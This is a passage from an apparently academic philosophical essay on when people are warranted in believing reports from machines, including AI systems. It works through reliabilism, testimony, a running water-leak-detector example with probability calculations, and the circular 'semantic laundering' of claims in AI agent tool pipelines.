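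James Beebe's proposal does take leak rates into account. He starts with all the cases that share a procedure and divides them until no further division would make a statistical difference. For valve 3, this means dividing by age, date of service and anything else that affects how often the reports are true. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that the method either fails to pick out a single type or makes reliability the same thing as truth, as happened when the engineer narrowed the group to one valve on one morning.

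Olsson suggests asking how ordinary people classify ways of forming beliefs. People shown a labrador tend to call it a dog, rather than an animal or a labrador, and he thinks they may also settle on a middle level when classifying ways of forming beliefs. Martin Jönsson tested the idea by showing people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asking how the characters had done it. Their answers largely agreed, and their estimates of reliability correlated with their judgements about whether the beliefs were justified. This is some evidence that people classify familiar cases similarly, though few people have a settled way of classifying reports that combine a pressure sensor with a language model. Olsson's suggestion also makes the answer depend on how people classify things, which is close to what Brandom argued.

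Goldman has more recently replied that one can recognise a reliable process without specifying its type. In his example, Geraldine sinks more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots at the local gym, and her friend Henry can tell that her technique is good without describing it in detail. This seems right, but Geraldine's next shot is very like the ones Henry has watched. With the detector, it is harder to tell whether a record from old valves supports a report about a valve that is both old and newly serviced.

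### The assessor's inference

When the colleagues of Brandom's pottery expert called her reliable, they accepted an inference from her belief to its truth. Similarly, an engineer who treats the detector as reliable accepts the inference "the system reports a leak, therefore there is a leak". She need not say so, and might show it by ordering a new seal as soon as the report arrives.

Such an inference depends on its subject matter as well as its logical form, so adding a premise can spoil it. "She struck the match, so it lit" is usually a good inference, but a bad one if we add that the match was wet. Similarly, the inference from report to leak is fairly good if the assessor assumes only that the valve is old, but poor if she also assumes that a technician serviced the site last week. Čukljević (2021), in *McDowell and Brandom on Observational Knowledge*, explains that two assessors who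 disagree in this way do not contradict each other, because their different assumptions make these different inferences.

Brandom thinks that someone who attributes knowledge does three things. If the engineer says the operator knew that valve 3 was leaking, she attributes to the operator a commitment to that claim and to whatever follows from it. She also treats the operator as entitled to that commitment, perhaps because the source is reliable. And she commits herself to the claim, so someone who thinks the valve is dry cannot say that the operator knew it was leaking.

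Sellars expected the person who makes the report to have reasons, and a simple reliabilist doesn't require them of anybody, but Brandom expects them of the assessor. The assessor can't make up the numbers, though, and she would be wrong to say that 84 per cent of leak reports across the whole network are true, because the figure is 32 per cent. Brandom's point is about how she chooses to describe the report, and his critics deny that she is as free to choose as he suggests.

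### Weighting the facades

Zalabardo thinks objective probabilities can settle the matter without anyone drawing a border. Facades count against the man's knowledge because they create a risk of error, so each facade should count in proportion to the probability that he is in front of it. Zalabardo simplifies by assuming that this probability falls with distance. The 999 facades in the county then count heavily against his knowledge, those in other states count less, and those in another galaxy make no practical difference.

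He also measures something other than the share of beliefs that are true. In the tradition of Nozick's sensitivity requirement, he asks how much more likely a person is to believe a proposition p if it is true than if it is false, and calls the result the tracking ratio:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{believes } p \mid p)}{\Pr(\text{believes } p \mid \text{not-}p)}$$

If we count reports as beliefs, the detector's tracking ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.02, or 47.5. The ratio does not depend on how often leaks occur, so it is the same in all three rows of the table. Multiplying the odds of a leak before a report by 47.5 gives the odds after it. Among old valves, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 5.3:1, which is the 84 per cent probability in the table. At newly serviced sites, they rise from 1:999 to about 1:21.

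The detector therefore gets one score, whereas the simple reliabilist gave it three. But if 47.5 is high enough for knowledge, a true report at a newly serviced site could be knowledge even though only one in 22 reports there is true. Zalabardo could reply that the other 21 are not knowledge because they are false, and that the true one appeared because the valve was leaking. Many people would still hesitate to say that an operator who believed all 22 reports knew about the one real leak.

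The tracking ratio also depends on which sound valves one counts. Suppose the detector gives a false alarm half the time when a fire crew is drawing water nearby, and 1 per cent of the time otherwise. If crews are drawing water during 2 per cent of the checks on sound valves, the false alarm rate is

$$0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.01 \approx 0.02$$

as before. Beside a fire service training yard, where crews draw water during 40 per cent of such checks, it would be about 0.21, and the tracking ratio would fall from 47.5 to about 4.6. The fire crews play the part of the facades. Zalabardo would weight them by how probable it is that a crew is drawing water at valve 3, but then someone has to say what determines that probability.

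Zalabardo holds that the laws of nature determine these probabilities. Sherrilyn Roush, whose work he builds on, thinks one must also hold fixed some facts about the person's actual situation. In her example, a palaeontologist studies a dinosaur and correctly concludes that it was a vegetarian. Given only the laws of nature and the dinosaur's diet, it is very unlikely that she would believe anything about it, since she might have become a carpenter or never have been born. Zalabardo replies that such possibilities reduce the top and bottom of his ratio by the same proportion and so leave it unchanged. The possibility that the water company never bought a detector also leaves the ratio unchanged, but the fire crews change it because they affect only the bottom. Someone who doubts that the laws of nature determine how likely a crew is to be outside a particular station on a particular morning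 will think that the reference class problem has returned as a problem about probabilities.

Zalabardo has a separate objection to Brandom's claim that knowledge without reasons can only be exceptional. Even if people nearly always have some reason for a belief, the reason may be too poor to justify it. A man sees his neighbour drinking from a glass and correctly believes that it holds water, but only because he wrongly thinks that she never drinks alcohol. Likewise, the operator might trust a reliable detector because she mistakes another model's certificate for its own. If the detector's reliability makes her belief knowledge, then knowledge without good reasons could be common even though beliefs held for no reason are rare.

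### Does knowledge depend on who is judging?

John McDowell makes a different objection, which concerns one of Brandom's favourite examples, the chicken sexer who can sort chicks by sex without knowing how he does it or even whether he is reliable. Brandom says that the sexer's knowledge is observational because the sexer did not reason his way to the belief. McDowell replies that if showing the belief to be justified requires an inference from the sexer's reliability, the knowledge is inferential, however the belief arose.

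Brandom eventually responded that their difference is mostly about words. Čukljević thinks this concedes too much and offers him a better answer. On his account, the sorter can have knowledge without anyone actually drawing the inference, as long as someone could properly attribute reliability to him and he is the sort of subject to whom people attribute knowledge at all. Čukljević admits that McDowell could still call this knowledge inferential, since the explanation of it mentions an inference. He thinks McDowell's stronger criticism is that the sorter's belief lacks the content an observational belief needs.

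Čukljević's distinction between actual and possible assessors matters when an operator believes a true leak report and tells nobody. If knowledge required an actual assessor, she would not know about the leak until someone judged that she did, which is hard to believe. If a possible assessor is enough, she may know already. But an assessor who uses old valves as the reference class would say that she knows, while one who uses newly serviced sites would deny it, so the answer still depends on the choice of reference class.

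Suppose an engineer writes in the incident log that the operator knew, and a regulator later writes that she did not. On one version of approved-list reliabilism, whether such a sentence is true depends on the speaker's standard, so both could be right, just as someone in Leeds who says "it is raining here" and someone in Cairo who says "it is not raining here" can both be right. But the engineer and the regulator seem to disagree, unlike the people in Leeds and Cairo. On another version, whether the sentence is true depends on the standard of whoever assesses it. Each must then reject what the other wrote. This preserves their disagreement, but neither is right in a way that the other has to accept.

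Many such disputes end when one side learns something. If the engineer had not heard about last week's service, she should give up the 84 per cent figure when the regulator shows her the maintenance file. The verdict's dependence on who is judging is a serious worry only when two people know the same facts and still disagree about how wide a range of cases to count. A practical way to choose between their views is to ask what they need the word "knows" for.

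### Informants and sources of information

Edward Craig (1990) made that question his starting point. He asked what social purpose the concept of knowledge serves, rather than looking for a definition that fits every example. People need true beliefs to act successfully, but they cannot observe everything for themselves, so they need to pick out others who can tell them. Craig proposed that we use the concept of knowledge to mark approved sources of information.

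As MacBain (2004) explains in *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants*, a good informant on some question has a true belief about it and a property the inquirer can detect that goes with being right about such questions. For an inquirer at the station, that property might be ten years' experience at the panel. At first, each inquirer wants someone who is accessible and willing to talk to her. But people also recommend informants to one another, so over time the concept of a good informant loses its ties to one person's needs and abilities. Craig calls this "objectivisation" and thinks it leads to the concept of a knower.

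Critics have questioned whether the two concepts are so close. Richard Feldman pointed out that someone can know something and refuse to tell anybody. Jonathan Dancy compared the knower with a doctor. A sick person wants a healer she can recognise, but being recognisable isn't part of being a doctor. MacBain notes in Craig's defence that he was not giving necessary and sufficient conditions, so a single counterexample does not refute him. That is fair, but it makes Craig's theory less useful for settling a disputed case such as the report about valve 3.

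Craig's distinction between an informant and a source of information is more directly relevant to machines. An informant is a co-operating member of our species who can see why the inquirer wants to know. Someone who asks whether valve 3 is leaking probably wants to know whether to shut it, so a good informant would mention that a fire crew is using the hydrant outside. A thermometer is only a source of information, and so is a person whose shivering shows that the room is cold.

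Craig ties knowledge to informants rather than sources of information, and he applies this distinction to the barns. One might say that the man knows he is looking at a barn if the alternative is a cottage, but not if it could also be a facade. Craig rejects the idea that knowledge is relative to alternatives in this way, and regards such a person as only a potential source of information. The detector is in a similar position if it can distinguish a leak from a sound valve in quiet conditions but not from a fire crew drawing water. Even without the fire crew, Craig would count the detector as a source rather than an informant, because it cannot understand what the operator is trying to do.

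A language model that answered the operator's question and added the news about the hydrant would do one of the things Craig expects of an informant. That would not make it a member of our species or give it our purposes, and Craig also requires belief. Under his distinction, the operator can still be a good informant for everyone else, even if the report on her screen was only a source of information for her. If she knows about the leak, the maintenance crew can rely on her as a colleague.

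### How much the stakes matter

Craig thought the standard for knowledge should be high, whatever the person asking needs. Someone who says "she knows" is recommending an informant to people whose purposes the speaker cannot foresee, and some of them may have a lot to lose. Feldman objected that this is too strict for ordinary life. A visitor asking where to find the best coffee would be happy with someone who was merely likely to be right. MacBain replied that people do look for informants who are very likely to be right, even if they sometimes cannot find them.

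The standard might instead rise with the stakes. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) discusses the best-known example. On a Friday, you see long queues at your bank and decide to pay in a cheque tomorrow, because you remember that the bank opens on Saturdays. It will in fact be open. If being wrong would cost you a small fine, you seem to know this. If being wrong would be disastrous, many people feel that you don't know until you have checked the opening hours. Pragmatic encroachment is the idea that practical stakes affect knowledge in this way.

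Opponents of pragmatic encroachment say that you know the same things whether the stakes are high or low, and that the stakes affect only what you ought to do. Pragmatic encroachment has the odd consequence that an operator at the pumping station could lose her knowledge of a leak because the company had connected a hospital to the line that afternoon, even though nothing about the valve or her evidence had changed. But it would also be strange for her to say, "I know that valve 3 is leaking, but I had better find out whether it is before I shut it."

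The operator can make many decisions without anyone settling whether she knows there is a leak. Suppose sending a technician costs £200 and a neglected leak causes £20,000 of damage. A visit is worth making if the chance of a leak is above 1 per cent, so even the 4.5 per cent figure for newly serviced sites is high enough to justify one. But suppose shutting a sound valve would do 19 times as much harm as waiting for someone to confirm a real leak. She should shut the valve at once only if the chance of a leak is above 95 per cent, so even the 84 per cent figure for old valves is too low.

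### Reliability for a particular user

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied reliabilism to computer simulations in a theory they called computational reliabilism. They were responding to the opacity of large programs, in which nobody can check every relevant step. On their account, a person is justified in believing something if the belief results from a reliable computational process, even if the process is opaque to her. Durán later extended the theory to some machine learning.

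Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek also require people to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. They list four places to look for such reasons:

- methods for checking that the program is correct and that it fits the world (verification and validation);
- tests of whether its results survive changes in the assumptions (robustness analysis);
- its history of successes and failures;
- the knowledge of experts.

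For the leak detector, the history would be the technicians' findings, not its own later readings. Jonathan Vogel illustrates the mistake of checking an instrument against its own readings with the example of Roxanne, who believes whatever her petrol gauge shows and never looks in the tank. Each time the gauge shows "full", she notes that it shows "full" and that the tank is full. From these notes she concludes that the gauge is accurate.

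Schmidt and Blatt accept the general approach but think that Durán and Formanek assign reliability to the wrong thing. A person's belief comes from the program together with her own interpretation of its output. If a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced user may be certain there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore lead one person to a belief through a reliable process and another through an unreliable one.

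Schmidt and Blatt's main example is a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map works for radiation from solid objects, so an officer must know not to rely on it in a laboratory where the source may not be solid. The map can also miss alpha and beta rays when gamma rays mask them. A mistake could put many people in danger, so Schmidt and Blatt would require a very high rate of true beliefs before calling the process reliable, and more thorough reasons for thinking it achieves that rate. Raising the requirements because of the danger depends, as they acknowledge, on accepting something like pragmatic encroachment, but requiring the officer to know the map's limits does not.

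Reliability can vary with the user without varying with the judge. Any assessor could try to measure how often a particular officer is right when she uses the map in a particular kind of building, because that rate is a matter of fact. But the assessor still has to choose the kind of building and, on Schmidt and Blatt's view, decide how high the rate should be given the harm an error could do.

Most users cannot make such an assessment, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Developers would give the certifiers a "construction model", which describes the system's main parts, the important design choices and the problems the developers expect in use. The certifiers would then examine the users' training as well as the machine.

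Two operators at newly serviced sites show why the training matters. One believes every leak report, and 4.5 per cent of the resulting beliefs are true. The other knows that such reports are usually false and believes them only if a camera shows water on the floor. If water is visible in 90 per cent of the cases where a report is true and in 1 per cent of the cases where it is false, then in 100,000 checks the second operator would accept about 86 of the 95 true reports and 20 of the 1,998 false ones. About 81 per cent of her beliefs would then be true. A certifier who tested only the detector would record the same 95 per cent detection rate and 2 per cent false-alarm rate for both operators.

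## Does an operator's acceptance give a report warrant?

One of the two operators at newly serviced sites believed every leak report, while the other believed a report only when the camera showed water. When a report was true and the floor was wet, both accepted it, and their log entries would look the same. Only the second operator had checked anything, so it is unclear what the word "accepted" in a log adds to the report beside it.

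The claim that an operator's acceptance matters could mean any of four things. Acceptance might give the report warrant it lacked. It might pass the system's existing warrant on to the operator. It might rest on warrant she has independently, for instance from a record of the system's past reports. Or it might only express her judgement that the system is reliable.

### Two detectors

Suppose one station has a worn detector. Half of its leak reports are false, but everyone at the company accepts them. Another station has a good detector, and 98 per cent of its leak reports are true, but everyone ignores them because of an old rumour about the manufacturer.

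| What acceptance does | Worn detector, which everyone accepts | Good detector, which everyone ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Creates warrant | The reports have warrant | The reports have none |
| Passes on the system's warrant | There is none to pass on | The warrant exists, but nobody receives it |
| Rests on the operator's own warrant | It depends on the operators' evidence | Evidence may exist, but nobody uses it |
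| Expresses a judgement of reliability | The judgement is false | The judgement would be true, but nobody makes it |

The idea that acceptance creates warrant gives the wrong result for both detectors. People cannot turn a lucky guess into knowledge by agreeing to believe it.

Some sociologists would say that an operator's acceptance can give a report warrant. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, mentions the Strong Programme in the sociology of knowledge, on which testimony can produce a social agreement that turns opinion into knowledge. Banknotes have value because people accept them, and knowledge might be a similar status that communities give to some of their opinions. A defender could add that the agreement has to be stable, and that agreement about the worn detector would end once technicians had opened enough valves and found them dry. But then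 the quality of the reports depends on whether the valves are dry, not on the agreement.

An operator's acceptance of a report can create permission to act. For example, company rules may let a crew dig up the road once she has accepted a leak report. This permission is easy to confuse with warrant, because either can make it reasonable to act.

Another view is that knowledge requires acceptance, but acceptance doesn't create warrant. According to Freiman, Keith Lehrer thinks that a person who learns something from an instrument must accept its output, accept that it is trustworthy, and be able to answer objections. On this view, nobody at the good detector's station knows about the leaks. That seems right, since nobody there believes there are leaks, but it doesn't count against the detector's reports.

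The claim that acceptance only expresses a judgement fits Brandom's view that to call a source reliable is to endorse an inference from its reports. The claim gives no wrong result for either detector, mainly because it leaves open where warrant comes from. But it isn't true of every case, since a company rule might require operators to treat each leak report as true until a technician has visited, and an operator could follow the rule while thinking the detector useless.

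The remaining possibilities are that the operator receives warrant from the system or has her own. Philosophers who choose between them usually ask whether a machine is more like a witness or a thermometer.

### Witness, thermometer or something else

Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, quote Sanford Goldberg's view that relying on a thermometer is only as good as the user's own grounds for trusting it, such as its past accuracy or the maker's reputation. Goldberg thinks relying on a person is different, because the hearer's justification depends partly on how carefully the speaker formed her own belief. So an operator needs independent warrant for a system's report if the system is like an instrument, but can get some of her warrant from the system if the report is like testimony.

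Ernest Sosa thinks an instrument must be reliable and its user must have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as repeated success. Freiman and Miller object that no instrument is perfectly reliable. Even the standard second comes from a weighted average of atomic clocks that tick at slightly different rates. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, replies that someone who reads 1:55:06 on a clock normally believes only that it is about 1:55, so a small error doesn't matter. This reply works less well for "valve 3 is leaking", which an operator can't round off the same way.

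Freiman has a different objection to applying the instrument model to systems that produce sentences. Accounts of instruments focus on the user's eyesight and the gauge rather than on the proposition she comes to believe. Accounts of testimony do deal with propositions, but on the usual view only people can testify, because a testifier has intentions, answers for what she says and can be trusted. Freiman therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs acquired from a nonhuman source in ordinary language. Iizuka points out that Freiman gives no conditions under which such a belief is justified. Without them, the category describes the operator's belief but doesn't help her decide whether to hold it.

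Christopher Green thinks a third kind is unnecessary. He would call a belief from a machine and a belief from a person both testimonial if they have the same content and epistemic status, come from the same ability in the hearer and feel the same to her. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony". But she allows that a passenger who discovers that an airport voice is automated can keep believing it, because what matters is that the announcement relays something known.

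Freiman and Miller take a middle position with their idea of quasi-testimony. A machine's linguistic output is quasi-testimony in a given context if designers built the machine to produce it in a way that people experience much like testimony, and if the output conforms to an epistemic norm that derives from, or closely resembles, the norm for human testimony in that context. They considered also requiring that the machine be capable of insincerity. Some machines arguably have this capability, since a call centre's automated system may tell callers that they are third in the queue just to keep them waiting. But the requirement would exclude a simple automated flight announcement, which people would count as an assertion if an employee made it.

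The sentence "valve 3 is leaking" can qualify if the designers meant it to appear only when there was good evidence and expected operators to read it like a colleague's note. The worn detector's sentences look the same, so any warrant would have to come from meeting the norm of appearing only on good evidence, not from resembling testimony.

Iizuka suggests sorting beliefs by what the recipient does with the output. One operator reads that valve 3 is leaking and believes it. Another knows that the program reports a leak whenever the pressure drops, and concludes only that the pressure has dropped. Iizuka would say that the first operator treats the system as a testifier and the second treats it as an instrument. This distinction explains how the same output can support two beliefs with different sources of warrant.

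### Learning what the speaker does not know

If acceptance passes on warrant, then presumably someone earlier in the chain had it. In an example from Freiman and Miller, a constable wonders how his wife Betty is. He asks a paperboy, who asks a woman hanging out laundry, who asks a neighbour, who asks Betty. The answer "she's fine" comes back the same way. The people in between are responsible only for relaying it accurately, but Betty knows how she is. At the pumping station the chain ends at a sensor, and nobody thinks the sensor knows anything.

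Jennifer Lackey argues in *Learning from Words* (2008) that people can come to know something from a speaker who doesn't know it herself. Her best-known example is a creationist teacher who thinks evolution is false but teaches it accurately because she considers this her duty. Her pupils come to know that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, although the teacher doesn't know this because she doesn't believe it. One might reply that the teacher merely relayed what biologists knew, as the paperboy relayed what Betty knew.

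Another of Lackey's cases avoids this reply. Brain surgery has left a woman called Bertha with two faults that cancel out. When she sees a deer she believes it is a horse, and when she believes she has seen a horse she tells people it was a deer. Her beliefs are false and her statements are insincere, yet what she says is nearly always true. Lackey thinks a hearer with no reason for doubt can learn from Bertha that there is a deer nearby, although nobody earlier in the chain knew it. On this view, a hearer can gain knowledge from a speaker whose statements are reliable even if her beliefs are not.

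The same could happen at the station if a sensor read 0.3 bar too high and a software error subtracted 0.3 bar. An engineer who found the two errors would correct them, but she might well agree that operators had learned about real leaks from the reports. Plantinga would probably disagree, since the reports were accurate only because of a malfunction. The case still differs from the stuck sensor, because the two errors always cancel and the reports follow the valve's state.

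Lackey herself does not extend testimony to instruments, since they lack the intentions and goals of persons. Freiman and Miller report that Billy Wheeler asks why instruments can't testify if a testifier needn't believe what she says. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, follow the reliabilists in holding that an AI system's outputs can be justified without any understanding or intention on its part, as long as it reliably tracks the truth.

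### Counter-closure

Lackey's cases conflict with a family of principles about where knowledge can come from. Closure principles hold that a person who competently deduces a conclusion from something she knows also knows the conclusion. Federico Luzzi named the reverse requirement "counter-closure", which holds that a person who knows a conclusion solely by deducing it from a premise must know the premise. The corresponding principle for testimony is that a hearer can learn something from a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it, and Bertha is meant as a counterexample to this principle.

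In 2005, Ted Warfield offered a counterexample to the version about deduction. A speaker counts 53 people in the audience and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. He has miscounted, and there are 52. His premise is false, so he cannot know it, but he seems to know that he has enough handouts. Defenders of counter-closure reply that his knowledge rests instead on a true belief close to the false one, for example that there are about 53 people.

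Even if counter-closure is correct for a person's own reasoning, it doesn't require the leak detector to know anything. An operator can know that the screen shows a leak report and that 98 per cent of such reports have been true, and she can reason from those premises. Only the principle about testimony would stop her learning from a system that lacks knowledge, and it applies only if she depends on the system's word and has no such premises.

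### Burge's entitlement

Tyler Burge's account is more favorable to an operator who has no premises about reliability. In "Content Preservation" (1993), he argued that people are entitled to accept what they understand when someone presents it as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. For Burge, an entitlement is a kind of warrant that a person can have without being able to explain it. He reasoned that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that a rational source is, other things being equal, a source of truth.

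Burge applied this to machines in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. No mathematician could check all the cases by hand. Some philosophers concluded that people could know the theorem only empirically, through evidence that the computer worked. Burge argued that a mathematician may rely on the computer much as she relies on a colleague, without using its reliability as a premise. Her knowledge of the theorem could still be a priori, meaning that its warrant does not come from sense experience.

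If operators have no reason for doubt, Burge's principle entitles them to accept reports from the worn detector as well as the good one. But Burge separates entitlement from knowledge. He held in 1993 that someone who depends on another's word for her knowledge has it only if the source has it too. An operator could therefore be entitled to accept the worn detector's report without knowing there is a leak, even when there is one.

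The inference from intelligibility to reason is less secure for language models. The computer in 1976 carried out checks that mathematicians had specified, so its output rested on their reasoning. A language model's hallucinated birthday is intelligible, but nobody worked it out or asserted it. The model learned from text that rational people wrote, which may support some presumption in its favour. But an operator who knows how such models produce sentences has reason to want more than intelligibility before she accepts one.

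### How an operator can add warrant

The operator who looked for water on the floor got mostly true beliefs from reports that were usually false. Iizuka gives a simple formula for this kind of filtering. Let a be the share of the system's reports that are true. Let b be the probability that the recipient judges a report correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The share of her resulting beliefs that are true is then

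$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

In Iizuka's example, a is 60 per cent and b is 90 per cent. Of 100 reports, she believes 54 of the 60 true ones and 4 of the 40 false ones, so about 93 per cent of her beliefs are true. With the worn detector, where a is 50 per cent, 90 per cent of her beliefs would be true with the same skill, compared with 50 per cent for operators who accept every report.

So a report that the operator accepts can have better warrant if she would have rejected it had it been false. The improvement comes from her means of telling true reports from false ones. Rereading the pressure value that the program used would not help if the sensor had stuck. Iizuka also warns that nobody yet knows how well people can spot an AI system's false statements. People tend to project human traits onto programs, so they may look for the signs that a person is mistaken.

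Many reports concern things that the operator cannot check, so her independent warrant has to come from reasons for trusting the system. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a good track record, the obvious reason, is not enough by itself for deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Developers usually test a network on new cases from the same distribution as its training cases, but networks that do equally well on this test can behave very differently in use. In some fields extreme events are fairly common and very varied, so even a large test will miss many of them. Because the network is opaque, scientists can rarely work out in advance where it will fail.

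Duede then asks whether scientists could trust a network as they trust an instrument. Some instruments depend on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks electrons out of a gas and produces a charge whenever the conditions are right. The user need not understand the process. Galileo, for example, improved his telescopes without knowing why lenses bend light as they do. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, follow a procedure whose principles their designers can state and defend. Duede thinks a deep network fits neither description, because its output depends on a learned calculation and nobody can state the principles behind it.

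Duede also argues that trusting the network as an expert does not work. A physicist may take a mathematician's word for a theorem, but only because there is a proof that others can examine. Duede cites John Hardwig's requirement that a chain of appeals to authority end with someone who has the evidence. This requirement is weaker than requiring every speaker to know, since it would let the creationist teacher's pupils learn from her. But Duede argues that even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can inspect them.

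Duede thinks scientists' reliance on deep learning can be justified in some new way, perhaps partly by experiments on the networks themselves. His argument against track records is weaker when the next case is like those the technicians have already checked. Galileo also had to find out by trial where his telescope worked. But a lens bends light the same way from one trial to the next, while one odd object in a picture can completely change a network's answer.

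### When nobody understands the system

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, gives an example of such an object. Researchers designed a small printed patch that makes image classifiers report a toaster, almost regardless of what else is in the picture. But her main argument is about responsibility.

Scientists constantly depend on colleagues' work that they could not check themselves. According to what Koskinen calls the necessary trust view, they therefore have to trust one another, not just rely on one another. Trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed, so it requires someone who can take responsibility. On this view, scientists can use an instrument they don't understand as long as somebody understands it and answers for it.

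Koskinen argues that many AI systems break this arrangement. They are opaque in Paul Humphreys's sense, meaning that human beings could never know everything relevant to how the systems reach their results. Even the developers cannot fully grasp them, so nobody can take full and informed responsibility. She thinks that computational reliabilism describes scientists' practice well but explains only reliance, not trust. Treating a scientist and her program as one extended agent doesn't help either. If the scientist has to notice when something goes wrong, she may miss subtle errors. If she doesn't have to, her colleagues must trust an agent even though nobody can examine much of its reasoning.

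Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that much AI is not opaque. Simple models that people can follow often do as well as deep networks on structured data, and one might be good enough for a water company's pressure readings. For opaque systems, Peters rejects Koskinen's assumption that taking responsibility for something requires fully understanding how it works. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does, although his brain is more complicated than any AI system. A researcher's own thinking is also partly opaque to her, so on Koskinen's assumption neither she nor anyone else could take responsibility for her conclusions.

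Peters proposes that developers take responsibility by designing, monitoring and controlling a system so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Scientific communities already deal with opaque human minds by checking results from outside, and developers and auditors could do the same with AI. He also worries that Koskinen's view would excuse companies from responsibility for their products. He admits that checks on AI may not yet be as thorough as those on scientists.

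Koskinen had partly anticipated the comparison with human minds. She argued that scientists must justify their claims publicly, and that others can assess the justification however the scientist came to believe the claim. Peters answers that people's explanations are often rationalisations after the fact, and that software can produce similar explanations for an AI system's output. This understates the difference. Colleagues can check a mathematician's proof even if she is wrong about how she thought of the theorem, but an explanation of why a network reported a leak does not let anyone check for the leak.

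The parents' liability for a broken window gives nobody a reason to believe what the child says. Even if an engineer took full responsibility for the worn detector, half of its reports would still be false. For the operator's warrant, the important part of Peters's proposal is that the system must be reliable. Accountability makes it more likely that somebody will measure the reliability and repair the detector. It also gives the operator someone to ask about choices such as how low to set the alarm threshold, which is closer to Koskinen's concern.

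### Semantic laundering

Programs can accept reports as well. An AI agent often calls other programs, known as tools, and adds their results to the text it works from. In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that common designs treat every tool result as an observation, even if another language model wrote it. In one of their examples, a medical tool that uses a language model returns a hypothesis of pneumonia with a confidence of 0.65. The system stores the hypothesis as an observation and may then assert it without qualification.

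They call it semantic laundering when a weakly supported claim gains high status by passing through a trusted interface, although nothing along the way has added support. In effect, the program works as if acceptance created warrant. At the station, the main model might flag a possible leak and query a "valve expert", which is a second language model. If the second model also reports a leak, the program files its answer beside the pressure readings.

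Romanchuk and Bondar define a claim's warrant as the observations behind it together with the rules that lead from them to the claim. A step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. They sort tools into three classes:

- observers, such as sensors and database queries, which return the state of the outside world;
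- computations, such as sorting and filtering, which transform existing observations in a fixed way;
- generators, such as language models, which produce new claims.

Only observers and computations should supply observations. Many designs don't distinguish them from other tools, and Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this makes circular justification inevitable. Their theorem of "inevitable self-licensing" assumes three things about a system. It treats the agent's claims and the tools' results as interchangeable. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it. And it lets a language model's claims influence whether it asserts a claim, asserts it conditionally or refuses to assert it.

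Suppose the agent claims that valve 3 is leaking and passes the claim to the expert tool, which returns another claim. The second assumption counts this new claim as an observation, and the third allows it to raise the status of the original. One generated claim can then help license another without the system observing anything new.

The argument supports less than the theorem's name suggests. Two claims can be of the same type without supporting each other circularly, as when one witness confirms another's story. An expert that sees only the agent's claim may just repeat it, but one that also receives a camera picture the agent has not seen can add new evidence. The third assumption is also only that generated claims *may* influence the result. The three assumptions therefore make circular support possible and hard to detect, but they don't guarantee it.

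Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that a better model cannot solve the problem, and in one respect they are right. Suppose a low pressure reading multiplies the odds of a leak by 36, from 1:9 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80 per cent. The expert, given no other information about the valve, agrees that there is probably a leak. If the program counts the expert's answer as a second observation of equal strength, it multiplies the odds by 36 again and gets 144:1, which is over 99 per cent. The probability should still be 80 per cent. A stronger expert would not correct this, because the mistake is in counting one reading twice.

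A better model can still make the stored claims more accurate. Suppose the company replaces an expert whose leak reports are true 60 per cent of the time with one whose reports are true 98 per cent of the time. The program will then store far fewer false reports as observations, and a reliabilist would say that the reports have gained warrant. Romanchuk and Bondar exclude this by assuming that the quality of whatever generates a claim never counts towards its status. They describe their position as anti-internalist, but it also rules out reliabilism. So their conclusion that a better model cannot add warrant follows largely from their definition of warrant, and not just from the way agents handle tools.

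They could reply that technicians' findings are observations and might validate a rule for trusting the new expert. That would be a reasonable extension of their theory, but a better model could then help once somebody had tested it.

Their classes also give odd results for particular tools. In their sample code, a confirmed result from an observer gets strong warrant, and a generator's result is always weak. A stuck pressure sensor counts as an observer, while a language model that is right 98 per cent of the time counts as a generator. A database query also counts as an observer, even though the database may contain a sentence written by a language model. The program would need to record where each claim came from as well as which tool returned it. An engineer could then trace a decision back to a pressure reading or a photograph, rather than only to an expert tool's recommendation.

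Even without a second model, an operator's acceptance can make a report look independently confirmed when it isn't. Suppose she clicks "accept" because the sentence on the screen is worded confidently, and the program stores "leak confirmed by operator". The next day the model processes this entry as a human observation and assigns a higher probability to a leak at valve 3. If enough operators do the same, the worn detector will seem to have an excellent record. The company can avoid this by storing what the operator checked, such as "water on the floor at 06:40", and leaving the confirmation field empty when she has checked nothing.

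## Do people accept machine reports when they should?

An operator who can't check a machine's report for herself can accept a false report or reject a true one. A warning that makes her more careful about false reports may also make her reject true ones. Researchers have studied both mistakes by showing people right and wrong answers from a machine and recording which they believed.

### What users think a model knows

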